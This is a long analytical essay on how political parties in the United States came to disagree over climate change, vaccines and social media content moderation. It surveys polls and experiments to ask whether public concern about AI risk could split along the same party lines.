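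*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) tested whether conservatives doubt climate change because they distrust scientists in general, regardless of what their leaders say. It compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree and many conservatives don't. Conservatives who took in more political news were much more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. A general distrust of scientists would not explain that difference. It makes sense if people learn to doubt climate change from political news and evolution somewhere else, such as at church.

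Tesler gave three pieces of evidence for this. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a dispute between parties, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country where greater interest in politics was associated with both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted man-made warming, but that agreement in Congress about evolution would make no difference.

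This is strong evidence that political messages matter, but people who follow the news hear their leaders' conclusions alongside claims that climate policy will raise petrol prices or eliminate jobs. Only the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the leaders' own position.

### Did Democrats provoke the doubt?

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats, so Republican leaders need not have started the change. They used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001, and used software to track party messages in news coverage over the same period. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were most closely associated with changes in Democrats' messages.

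Timing alone can't prove that the messages caused the doubt, since a new climate bill could make Democrats talk more and Republicans doubt more at the same time. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans in which they controlled which party's message people saw, so within the experiment the messages came before any change in doubt. The participants were volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and the experiment can't show how long the effect would last.

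Al Gore was the most famous Democratic voice on climate change, but the polling doesn't fit a simple backlash against him. In March 2007, weeks after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award, Gallup found that 58% of Democrats worried a great deal about global warming, up from 35% in 2004. The share of Republicans who did had also risen, from 15% to 24%, the highest in any year from 2001 to 2016. By 2010 it had dropped to 11%. If Gore provoked a backlash, it took at least a year to appear, and by then Barack Obama had become president, the economy had collapsed and Congress was considering a climate law.

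### What the remedy contributed

Reducing emissions means burning less coal, oil and gas, which in practice has usually meant government regulation. McCright and Dunlap write that organised opposition began in the early 1990s, when conservative think tanks and foundations reacted to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. With support from oil and coal companies, these groups promoted a few scientists who disputed the evidence. When Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders also attacked the evidence.

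The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of rich countries, which gave these groups a specific policy to oppose. McCright and Dunlap write that conservatives saw a treaty like this as a threat to economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) quotes the Republican senator Rand Paul calling American cooperation on climate "anti-American and anti-freedom".

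Carbon pricing, which makes companies pay for their emissions, provoked another fight. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, but it failed in the Senate. Dunlap and colleagues describe how groups in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, turned general anger at Obama against the bill. The billionaires Charles and David Koch, whose company owns oil refineries, helped fund some of these groups. By the 2010 elections, McCright and Dunlap note, scepticism about climate change had become a test of loyalty for Republican candidates.

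Republicans' belief in climate change fell most steeply between 2008 and 2010, when the climate legislation they disliked seemed most likely to pass. That fits Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion. But a new Democratic president also took office in those years, and opponents of climate science ran a well-funded campaign against it, so the polls can't show how much of the fall was due to dislike of the legislation.

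Other comparisons suggest that disliking the remedy isn't enough to make a problem a party issue. By 1990 the federal government had regulated air pollution for decades, yet Republicans worried about it as much as Democrats did. Interest in politics widened the left-right divide over climate change in the United States but not in Europe, even though European governments accepted the Kyoto Protocol and the United States never ratified it. The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence, however, because European conservatives may object less to regulation.

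Leaders' cues alone don't seem to explain the divide either. Guber notes that Democrats and Republicans in Congress had voted differently on the environment since the 1970s, but for decades party made little difference to how much voters cared about it. The most plausible account is that the remedy gave companies and conservative groups a reason to fight, and politicians and the media brought that fight to voters.

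The partisan divide also extended to problems that had little to do with Kyoto. Guber measured people's worry about six environmental problems, including toxic waste and rainforest loss, on a combined scale from 0 to 18. After adjusting for age, income and similar differences, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. Dislike of climate policy may have spread to these other problems because people associated them with it, and the censorship explanation depends on this kind of spread. Republicans may equally have turned against environmental regulation as a whole.

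### How far AI resembles climate change

Opponents of economic regulation were right that reducing emissions would require some form of it. But most measures against an AI catastrophe, such as testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, don't require limits on political opinion. Advocates of these measures could therefore try to correct the confusion between them and speech rules, whereas climate campaigners could not truthfully say that their goal didn't require economic regulation.

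But AI laws also impose costs on companies, and a Republican could come to doubt the danger of AI for that reason, without thinking about censorship. The climate precedent supports this explanation at least as well as the censorship one.

Warnings about AI also come from different people than warnings about the climate did. Scientists and Democratic politicians gave the best-known climate warnings, and much of the fossil fuel industry tried to discredit them. The heads of leading AI companies, by contrast, have themselves warned that their products could cause human extinction. A Republican can't dismiss such a warning as an attack on business by people who dislike capitalism, and the industry is less likely to unite in denying the risk. Some critics already say, however, that the warnings serve to entrench those companies. And if Republicans already resent technology companies for deleting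 posts, a warning from one of them may be less persuasive than one from an independent scientist.

Climate change reached the national agenda in 1988, but nine years later the parties still hardly differed on whether its effects had begun. The gap took about twenty years to pass 30 points. ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in November 2022, so even if the parties were equally afraid of AI in 2026, that would be weak evidence that they will be equally afraid in 2040. But AI could divide them much faster, because people can already compare it to climate change, as Donald Trump has.

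## What happened when vaccines and speech rules became one quarrel?

Speech rules were central to the fight over COVID-19 vaccines, though they had almost no part in the one over climate change. Social media companies deleted false claims about the vaccines, federal officials urged them to delete more, and Republican politicians attacked the deletions along with the vaccine mandates. This makes the vaccine fight a good place to look for evidence that resentment of speech rules can turn one party against a safety measure.

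### Before the parties divided

In 2001, 94% of Americans told Gallup that it was extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2019 the figure had fallen to 84% (Walker 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*), but party had little to do with the decline. Gallup reported after a December 2019 survey that the decline had happened before 2015 and in almost every group, and that opinion within each party had been fairly flat since then.

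There were early signs that this could change. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts*, a review, describes two small studies from after the 2016 election. In a survey of 518 voters, Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than other voters, but no clear difference remained after the researchers controlled for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment with 316 people, Trump supporters who read his tweets criticising vaccines became more hesitant than those who read his tweets about golf. Both studies used volunteers who were easy to recruit, so they can't show how common these attitudes were.

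### The HPV vaccine

A vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, had already become a political issue. In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, recommended the new vaccine for girls aged 11 or 12. Its manufacturer, Merck, then helped pay for a campaign to make schools require it. Women's groups supported the requirement and religious conservatives opposed it, partly because they feared that vaccinated girls would have more sex. The governor of Texas ordered a mandate, which the legislature overturned, and the governor of New Mexico vetoed another. By 2009 only Virginia and the District of Columbia required the vaccine for school.

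The vaccine against hepatitis B, which also spreads through sex, had not caused a similar political division. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference to Merck's decisions, which implies that the HPV vaccine's link to sex didn't make the division inevitable. Health officials had required the hepatitis B vaccine, like every other mandatory childhood vaccine, through an administrative process that drew little attention. Merck's campaign instead brought the HPV vaccine before state legislatures, where politicians split along party lines.

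In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested how much people's views of the vaccine depend on who makes the arguments. In 2007 they asked 1,538 Americans to weigh the vaccine's risks against its benefits, and combined the answers into a four-point scale. They compared people who favour traditional authority and self-reliance with people who favour equality and shared responsibility. The two groups were 0.16 points apart among participants who read no arguments, and 0.57 points apart among those who read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, with no names attached.

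Other participants read the same two arguments next to photographs of invented experts, whose book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, revealed their values. When each expert took the side that readers would expect, the estimated gap was 0.83 points. When the experts swapped sides, it was 0.16, the same as among people who had read nothing.

The last two figures are a statistical model's estimates for readers who match one expert as closely as possible and differ from the other as much as possible. Few real messengers would match their audience so well. Values and messengers together explained only about 7% of the variation in people's answers.

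The HPV dispute also shows how political coverage affects trust. *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (Fowler and Gollust, 2015) compared a national survey with news coverage in all fifty states. In states where the news dwelt more on political conflict over the vaccine, people were less supportive of HPV requirements and of state immunisation programmes generally, and less confident in doctors and the government. Those states may have differed in other ways, so the survey included an experiment in which some participants read about the conflict. Among people who were unlikely to have already heard of it, reading about it clearly reduced confidence in doctors, but the evidence that it reduced support for immunisation programmes was marginal.

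*Controversy undermines support for state mandates on the human papillomavirus vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which people who learned that HPV vaccine mandates were controversial became less supportive of the mandates, but no less supportive of immunisation in general. The HPV case therefore offers little evidence that a quarrel over one measure spreads to related ones. These results also concern the public as a whole, not the gap between the parties.

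In a plain-language summary for The Society Pages (2015), Fowler and Gollust add that participants who heard only medical disagreements did not become distrustful. They also found that journalists kept mentioning the political fight after states had moved on to milder measures, such as educating the public. In 2015, stories about measles still mentioned a 2011 argument between two Republican presidential candidates over the Texas mandate.

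### From COVID-19 vaccines to measles vaccines

*Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?* found that people's intentions to get vaccinated were already strongly associated with their party in May and June 2020, before a vaccine existed. The gap then widened because Republicans became less willing while Democrats' intentions held steady, according to research cited in *Demographic Differences in Compliance with COVID-19 Vaccination Timing and Completion Guidelines*. By late October 2021, 27% of American adults were still unvaccinated, and 60% of those were Republicans. The parties still disagree about whether these vaccines are safe for children. The Association of Immunization Managers' *Trust In Vaccines* reports that 80% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans are confident that they are.

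The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a better test of whether the quarrel spread, because it is decades old and has nothing to do with COVID-19. The Pew Research Center has asked four times whether healthy children should have to get it to attend public school. Yam, Kikuchi and Pula (2025), in *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?*, give the share who said yes:

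| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 83% | 79% | 4 points |
| October 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| March 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| October 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 points |

Democrats hardly changed their views, so nearly all of the gap came from Republicans changing theirs. The censorship explanation predicts this pattern for AI, and the pattern is much clearer for vaccines than it was for climate change. People switching parties can't explain much of the gap. The share of Democrats who wanted to leave the vaccination decision to parents was 12% in 2019 and 14% in 2025, and it should have fallen if sceptics had left the party in large numbers.

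Republicans' opinion of the vaccine fell much less than their support for requiring it. In 2016, 91% of Republicans said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed the risks, and in 2025 78% still did, compared with 92% of Democrats. Since 47% of Republicans would let parents refuse the vaccine, at least a quarter of Republicans think its benefits outweigh its risks but oppose requiring it.

In the AI case, the censorship explanation ends with people doubting the danger itself. The equivalent here would be Republicans coming to fear measles less, but Pew's questions can't show whether that happened because they are about the vaccine, which is the remedy. A Gallup question comes closer by asking whether vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Walker reports that 93% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said in October 2026 that they were not. But someone who heard something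 bad about vaccines could change their answer without changing their mind about any disease.

The same poll found a slight recovery in support for childhood vaccines, with 72% of Americans saying it is extremely or very important to vaccinate children, up from 69% two years earlier. Walker gives a figure of 27% for Republicans, down from 52% in 2019. That figure probably counts only those who answered "extremely". The article says it also includes those who answered "very", but so low a share is hard to reconcile with 72% for the whole country.

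Other polls from 2026 show that the parties still agree on a good deal. *One Year In* (2026), a probability-based poll of 2,205 adults by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77% supported school vaccine requirements, including majorities in both parties. In October KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) shows that the sceptics are a large minority of the party.

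Behaviour has changed as well. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major resurgence in measles. By then the federal government was recommending fewer routine vaccines, so these trends can't be entirely a delayed effect of the pandemic.

### The removals go to court

Some people fear that AI risk will become a partisan issue through its association with content moderation, and COVID-19 vaccines are the closest precedent. A dangerous disease was spreading, and platforms restricted what people could say about it. The Biden administration pressed Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to remove false claims about the pandemic, so anyone who disliked the removals could blame the same officials who were recommending the vaccine.

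In 2022, the Republican attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration. They argued that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by pressuring platforms into censoring people. The case reached the Supreme Court as Murthy v. Missouri.

The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against the plaintiffs in June 2024 because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. To get a court order, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant is responsible for the harm. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts, as Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own rules and might have removed the posts anyway. The plaintiffs also wanted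 protection against future suppression, which *Murthy v. Missouri A Case of Standing*, an article from the lawyers' association MSBA, distinguishes from a complaint about past removals.

The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, whether the deleted claims were false, or whether the removals had done any good. The three dissenters, Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch, did address the First Amendment, and National Review reports that they thought at least one plaintiff was entitled to a court order.

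Each side nonetheless claimed more than the courts had given it. In *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024), the advocacy group Free Press welcomed the 2024 decision and claimed in the full title that it also affirmed the government's responsibility to protect the public from online misinformation. In March 2026 the Trump administration, which had inherited the case, settled it. According to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*, the agreement bars the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and a federal cybersecurity agency from threatening platforms or directing them to suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years, covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states, and still allows agencies to tell a platform that a post is wrong.

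Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general and was by then a Republican senator, announced the agreement in a press release titled "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech" (2026). But the settlement was an agreement between the two sides, and no court had made a final ruling on the First Amendment question. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that "no movement" had experienced more censorship in recent years than Trump's. Republican leaders were telling their voters that the removals had been an attack on them as a group. Two of the three agencies in the agreement were health agencies.

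It is harder to say how many voters made the connection themselves. Republicans could have come to dislike the removals and the vaccines for separate reasons, so finding out would take a survey that tracked the same people's views on both over time.

### Did removing claims cause distrust?

Removing claims could plausibly make people trust the remaining ones less. If a platform deletes posts that question a vaccine, readers learn very little from seeing that most remaining posts praise it. Readers who learn of the deletions might also wonder what else they aren't allowed to see.

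This argument applies less well to AI. Companies mostly stop their chatbots from producing insults, sexual material or dangerous instructions, none of which is an argument that AI risk doesn't exist. People who think the risk is exaggerated can say so freely on any large platform. The vaccine case may therefore lead us to overestimate how much distrust speech rules would create about AI.

Research on the platforms' vaccine policies has mostly measured whether they reduced the spread of the claims they targeted. In a 2023 study of Facebook in the journal Science Advances, David Broniatowski and colleagues found that the company removed some posts and pages opposed to vaccines, but overall engagement with such content did not fall. The remaining content became more misleading and more politically polarised. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19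 pandemic* examined only public tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and some topics it classed as scepticism about vaccines may have been political commentary.

Neither study can show how the removals affected trust. Researchers can count posts and reactions, but they can't count the readers who privately conclude that the government is hiding something. They also could not compare the United States with an otherwise identical country where platforms had deleted nothing. The studies do weaken one defence of the removals, because if the policies hardly reduced people's exposure to false claims, they had less benefit to weigh against any distrust they caused.

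The removals can't have started the division, because Republicans were already less willing than Democrats to get vaccinated in the spring of 2020, before there was a vaccine to make false claims about. Platforms had, however, already begun to delete other claims about the virus. Later timing is less helpful. Pew found a large drop in Republican support for school vaccine requirements between October 2019 and March 2023, but that period includes the removals, the vaccine mandates, school closures and a change of president. Support fell another 5 points by October 2025, although Twitter had stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 falsehoods in late 2022. That further drop may reflect lasting resentment or other causes.

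Resentment of mandates is probably the strongest rival explanation. Republicans' views changed far more on whether schools should require the vaccine than on whether it is worth having, as one would expect if they had come to resent compulsion. In the 2020 survey of vaccine intentions, Democrats and Republicans who thought public authorities should be able to make everyone get vaccinated had about half the odds of planning to refuse the vaccine, rather than accept it, compared with others in their party. But this could also be because people who wanted the vaccine anyway had less reason to object to a mandate.

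Party leaders are another possible cause. Larsen and colleagues (2023) write in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* that Republican leaders often downplayed the danger of COVID-19 while amplifying false claims about the vaccine. Voters who heard both messages from them would have had reason to refuse the vaccine even if platforms had deleted no posts.

Republicans have also lost trust in the experts. Yam and colleagues found that 35% of Republicans, down 13 points since 2016, think the best available evidence influences medical scientists' findings on childhood vaccines most of the time, compared with 66% of Democrats. They also found that 45% of Republicans think drug companies' interests influence those findings most of the time. This distrust is an alternative explanation to the removals, but it could also be a result of them, since scientists advised the agencies that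 asked for posts to be taken down.

Trust in health agencies seems to depend heavily on who runs them. In polls by Harvard and de Beaumont, Democrats' trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% in spring 2025 to 34% in spring 2026, while the Trump administration was changing vaccine policy. Republicans' trust rose only from 63% to 67%. The size of this partisan shift depends on the question, since Democrats were still ahead, by 55% to 43%, when KFF asked in January 2026 about trust in the CDC for vaccine information specifically. Still, Democrats lost much of their trust in the agency without any complaint about deleted posts.

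### When Republicans recommended the vaccine

Republicans' refusal of the vaccine may have depended partly on who was recommending it. In a 2021 experiment with unvaccinated Republicans, Sophia Pink and colleagues showed some of them an endorsement by Republican politicians, including Trump, and others an endorsement by Democrats. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported 7.0% higher intentions to get vaccinated than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than a neutral comparison group. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement also had more negative attitudes to the vaccine than those who saw the Republican one.

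*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 387 unvaccinated Trump voters saw either a video of Trump recommending the vaccine, facts from a public health expert, or neither. Compared with people who saw neither, those who watched Trump were 85% more likely to say they would get vaccinated as opposed to saying they wouldn't. This relative increase is much smaller than 85 percentage points, and the estimate is rough because each group was small.

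Trump's endorsement could also do harm. In an experiment from October 2020, *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) found that his endorsement reduced the share of Americans who intended to get vaccinated by about 9 points and pushed the parties further apart. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 points and worked about equally well in both parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out both the drop and the polarisation. A trial in April 2021, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found a hint that Fauci was especially unconvincing to conservatives, so he may have lost some of this appeal by then.

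All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, but Larsen and colleagues measured actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they ran an online advertising campaign in roughly a thousand counties, with a video that included Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. By comparing these counties with similar ones that had no advertisements, they estimated that the campaign led to 103 more vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in total, at about $1 each. If the advertisements had done nothing, chance alone would have produced a result at least this favourable nearly 10% of the time. The campaign probably worked, but researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

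The April 2021 trial found only mixed evidence that Trump was an especially effective messenger for conservatives. The paper's explanation is that half of American adults had already been vaccinated by then, which left a more reluctant group to persuade, and that political argument had hardened people's views. Republicans who want to warn their voters about AI might therefore have more success before the subject becomes partisan.

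## Why do Republicans and Democrats disagree about content moderation?

Platforms removed posts on many subjects besides vaccines, and Republicans and Democrats disagree about such removals in general. The censorship explanation starts from this disagreement. The disagreement is fairly new, though, and its size depends on the kind of speech and who would restrict it.

Since 2018, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they would rather restrict false information online, even if that limits freedom of information, or protect that freedom, even if it lets false information circulate. In 2018, 39% wanted the federal government to restrict false information, according to the First Amendment Coalition, and the parties were close together. By 2021 they had moved apart. Pew's *How Americans view government restriction of false information online* (2021) reports that 65% of Democrats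 wanted government restrictions, while a slightly larger share of Republicans preferred to protect freedom of information.

The table compares figures from 2023 with the most recent ones, from Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025), a probability-based survey of 5,123 adults.

| Who should restrict what | Democrats, 2023 | Republicans, 2023 | Gap, 2023 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Gap, 2025 |
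|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, false information | 70% | 39% | 31 points | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Tech companies, false information | 81% | about 47% | about 34 points | 73% | 47% | 26 points |
| Tech companies, extremely violent content | 83% | 61% | 22 points | 65% | 51% | 14 points |

The partisan gap over government restrictions halved in two years, mostly because Democrats changed their minds. Democrats supported such restrictions most when Joe Biden was president and least when Donald Trump was. Republican support has been steadier, but it fell after Biden took office. People in both parties therefore seem to base their answers partly on whether they trust the current president with that power. On the question about tech companies, which depends less on who is president, the gap was still 26 points.

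Most people in both parties think it likely that platforms intentionally censor political views. In 2018, 85% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats thought so (Fortune, *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views*, 2018). Two years later the figures were 90% and 59% (Axios, *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints*, 2020). By 2024, 83% of all adults thought so, and the belief was growing among Democrats (Anderson, *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*, 2024).

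The parties differ more on which side technology companies favour. In 2018, 64% of Republicans said major technology companies supported the views of liberals over conservatives, while 16% of Democrats thought the companies favoured conservatives. Among all Americans, the share who see a liberal bias stayed at 43% or 44% in four surveys from 2018 to 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2024).

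Some platform rules don't divide the parties much. In a survey from May and June 2026, nearly six in ten Americans supported banning children under 16 from social media (SSRS, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that supporters far outnumbered opponents in both parties. Such a ban restricts a lot of speech, but it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable.

### The events that hardened the two sides

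Most Republicans already suspected platforms of censorship by 2018, before the best-known disputes, so those disputes can't have created the suspicion, though they did give each side examples to cite.

In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, several social media companies banned him while he was still president. They said his posts broke their terms of use and his rhetoric could lead to more violence. A Pew survey that month, republished as AllSides' *Republicans, Democrats at odds over social media companies banning Trump* (2021), found that 58% of adults supported the bans, but the parties were sharply split. Supporters thought the companies were applying their rules to a powerful man during an emergency, while opponents thought a few executives were silencing an elected president.

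In April 2022 the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board in the Department of Homeland Security. Ruth Appel, a researcher writing in The Conversation, describes it as an effort to develop best practices for countering disinformation. Many Republicans saw it as a government body that would decide what was true, and the administration paused the board after three weeks.

Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and in December he began giving internal documents to selected journalists, who published them as the "Twitter Files". The first instalment was about Twitter's decision, shortly before the 2020 election, to block links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. Conservatives took the documents as proof that Twitter's staff had suppressed a story that could hurt Democrats. Critics replied that the documents showed employees arguing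 over how to apply a rule. Matt Taibbi, who published that instalment, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision, and that Twitter had received removal requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign.

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, which many conservatives took as an admission of bias at Meta. Critics suspected that Meta wanted to please Trump, who returned to office 13 days later and signed an order on "ending federal censorship" on his first day back.

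An article from AEI, a right-of-centre think tank, argued that declining public support for policing falsehoods strengthened the case for both Meta's decision and Trump's order. But the decline came from Democrats, who may have been reacting to Trump's return more than embracing free speech, and 60% of Americans still wanted tech companies to restrict false information. *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (2025), by four political scientists, makes a similar objection.

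### Facts, values or favouritism

Two people can disagree about removing a post because only one of them thinks it is false. They may agree that it is false but disagree about whether platforms should remove false posts. Or one may want to keep the post because it helps their party. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, call these the "fact gap", the "preference gap" and "party promotion", and designed an experiment to separate them.

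In a study in the summer of 2021, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a probability-based panel each saw two false political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the opposing party. To minimize disagreement about whether the headlines were true, the researchers told everyone that independent fact-checkers had established that they were false.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
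|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Democrats showed some favouritism. They wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans but only 64% of those that suited their own party. Republicans wanted to remove 34% of each. Even for headlines that suited Democrats, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to want removal, so most of the disagreement was about whether to remove headlines at all rather than which party they suited.

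Some of the fact gap remained, because people still rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, more often when the headline suited their party. Appel and colleagues therefore looked only at people who accepted that the headline was false, and found that Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The result was similar for eight headlines that both parties considered about equally inaccurate. They also estimated that 62% of the Democrats' favouritism on removal came from believing the headlines that suited them, so much of it may have been honest error.

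The experiment's results may not generalize, because its 18 headlines mostly attacked politicians and people answered about half a year after the Capitol attack and the ban on Trump. It also can't show whether the preference gap comes from deeply held values or from party leaders, who had been telling their voters for years that platforms removed too much or too little.

Some evidence suggests that political leaders contribute to the disagreement. Appel and colleagues cite 2009 research by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. In 2003, Democratic congresswoman Lynn Woolsey warned that concentrated media ownership could lead to censorship. Twenty years later, Republican Nicholas Langworthy complained that large technology companies censored conservatives. If the disagreement came from values people learn in childhood, the parties would probably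 not have switched positions so quickly.

But American leaders can't be the whole explanation, because people on the right are less keen on moderation in most of the other countries that researchers have compared. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called members of a group "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. In eight countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to want the platform to delete the post or suspend its author. The difference ranged from 14 points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom. South Africa and Slovakia showed no clear difference.

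People's general view of free speech predicted their answers in all ten countries. In the United States, those who most wanted protection from harm were about 30 percentage points more likely to support deletion or suspension than those who most valued free speech. Overall, 56% of Americans supported deletion or suspension, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 82% of people in France. Republicans who oppose removals may therefore be expressing a common American view about speech as well as a party position.

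### Do the rules fall harder on conservatives?

Republicans might also oppose moderation because they expect it to be used against them. Twitter did suspend conservatives more often. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study in Nature by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, who sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

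Mosleh and colleagues argue that this difference is not evidence of bias, because the two groups had behaved differently before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, then counted the links that each user had shared. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A rule that suspends people for sharing such links would therefore suspend a larger share of the Trump group, even if a platform enforced it automatically and without data on users' politics.

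Conservatives can reasonably reply that the people who rate the sites may not be neutral. If fact-checkers and academics mostly lean left, they may notice errors on conservative sites more quickly than errors elsewhere. A platform could then apply their ratings consistently and still treat conservatives unfairly. The libertarian magazine Reason used the study to question JD Vance's claim that platforms enforced their rules with a political bias, but it expected its readers to object to the word "misinformation".

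Mosleh and colleagues had tried to meet this objection by also collecting ratings from groups of ordinary people with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and the difference was still about fourfold. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. However, a website's overall rating is only a rough guide to the quality of a single post, and ordinary people may repeat what they have heard about a site's reputation.

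A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) instead of website ratings. Users can attach a note to a post they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether the note is helpful. X publishes the note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The study examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

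Of these proposed notes, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among posts whose notes passed, Republicans wrote 70%, or 2.3 times as many as Democrats. If left-leaning users had been targeting Republicans unfairly, the requirement for agreement should have filtered out many of their notes and lowered the Republican share. Renault and colleagues also found in a random sample of posts that Democrats still posted more than Republicans on X, so the number of posts doesn't explain why Republicans were overrepresented.

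This is good evidence that biased fact-checkers don't explain the whole difference in misinformation. But it doesn't show that every moderation decision was fair, and Mosleh and colleagues say their data can't rule out bias. Twitter may also have suspended some accounts for reasons other than misinformation, since the study covered the months around the Capitol attack.

The conservative objection is also stronger for rules that have little to do with accuracy. From 2018 to 2023, for example, Twitter's rules banned "misgendering", or deliberately referring to transgender people as the sex they were born as. Many conservatives consider such statements true, so even a moderator who applied the rule consistently would have been enforcing one side of a political dispute. Counting misleading posts can't settle whether such a rule is neutral.

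The censorship explanation depends less on whether enforcement was biased than on whether Republicans believe it was. If conservatives share more posts that break a rule, they will keep seeing friends suspended and posts deleted even if enforcement is fair. Appel and colleagues suggest that such experiences might be one reason Republicans support removal less.

### Where the parties agree

People mostly ignore the author's party when they judge particular posts. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a late 2021 survey in which 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases. The cases varied in subject, the harm that followed, the author's party and whether the author had posted similar content before. People chose to remove Holocaust denial in 71% of cases, denial of the 2020 election result in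 69%, anti-vaccination posts in 66% and climate change denial in 58%.

Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts of any kind, and most chose to leave climate denial online. But most Republicans wanted to remove Holocaust denial, the only subject on which the parties agreed about the facts. Disagreement about facts doesn't explain the whole gap, because Republicans with accurate beliefs were still less likely to act than Democrats with accurate beliefs.

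Other experiments found much less demand for moderation in either party. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024), 5,130 Americans saw posts about gay people, a devout Christian or a billionaire, some of them rude, bigoted or threatening. When the post attacked gay people, 58% wanted the platform to take some action, compared with 36% for the Christian and 21% for the billionaire. Even when the post threatened violence against gay people, only about half wanted it removed or its author suspended.

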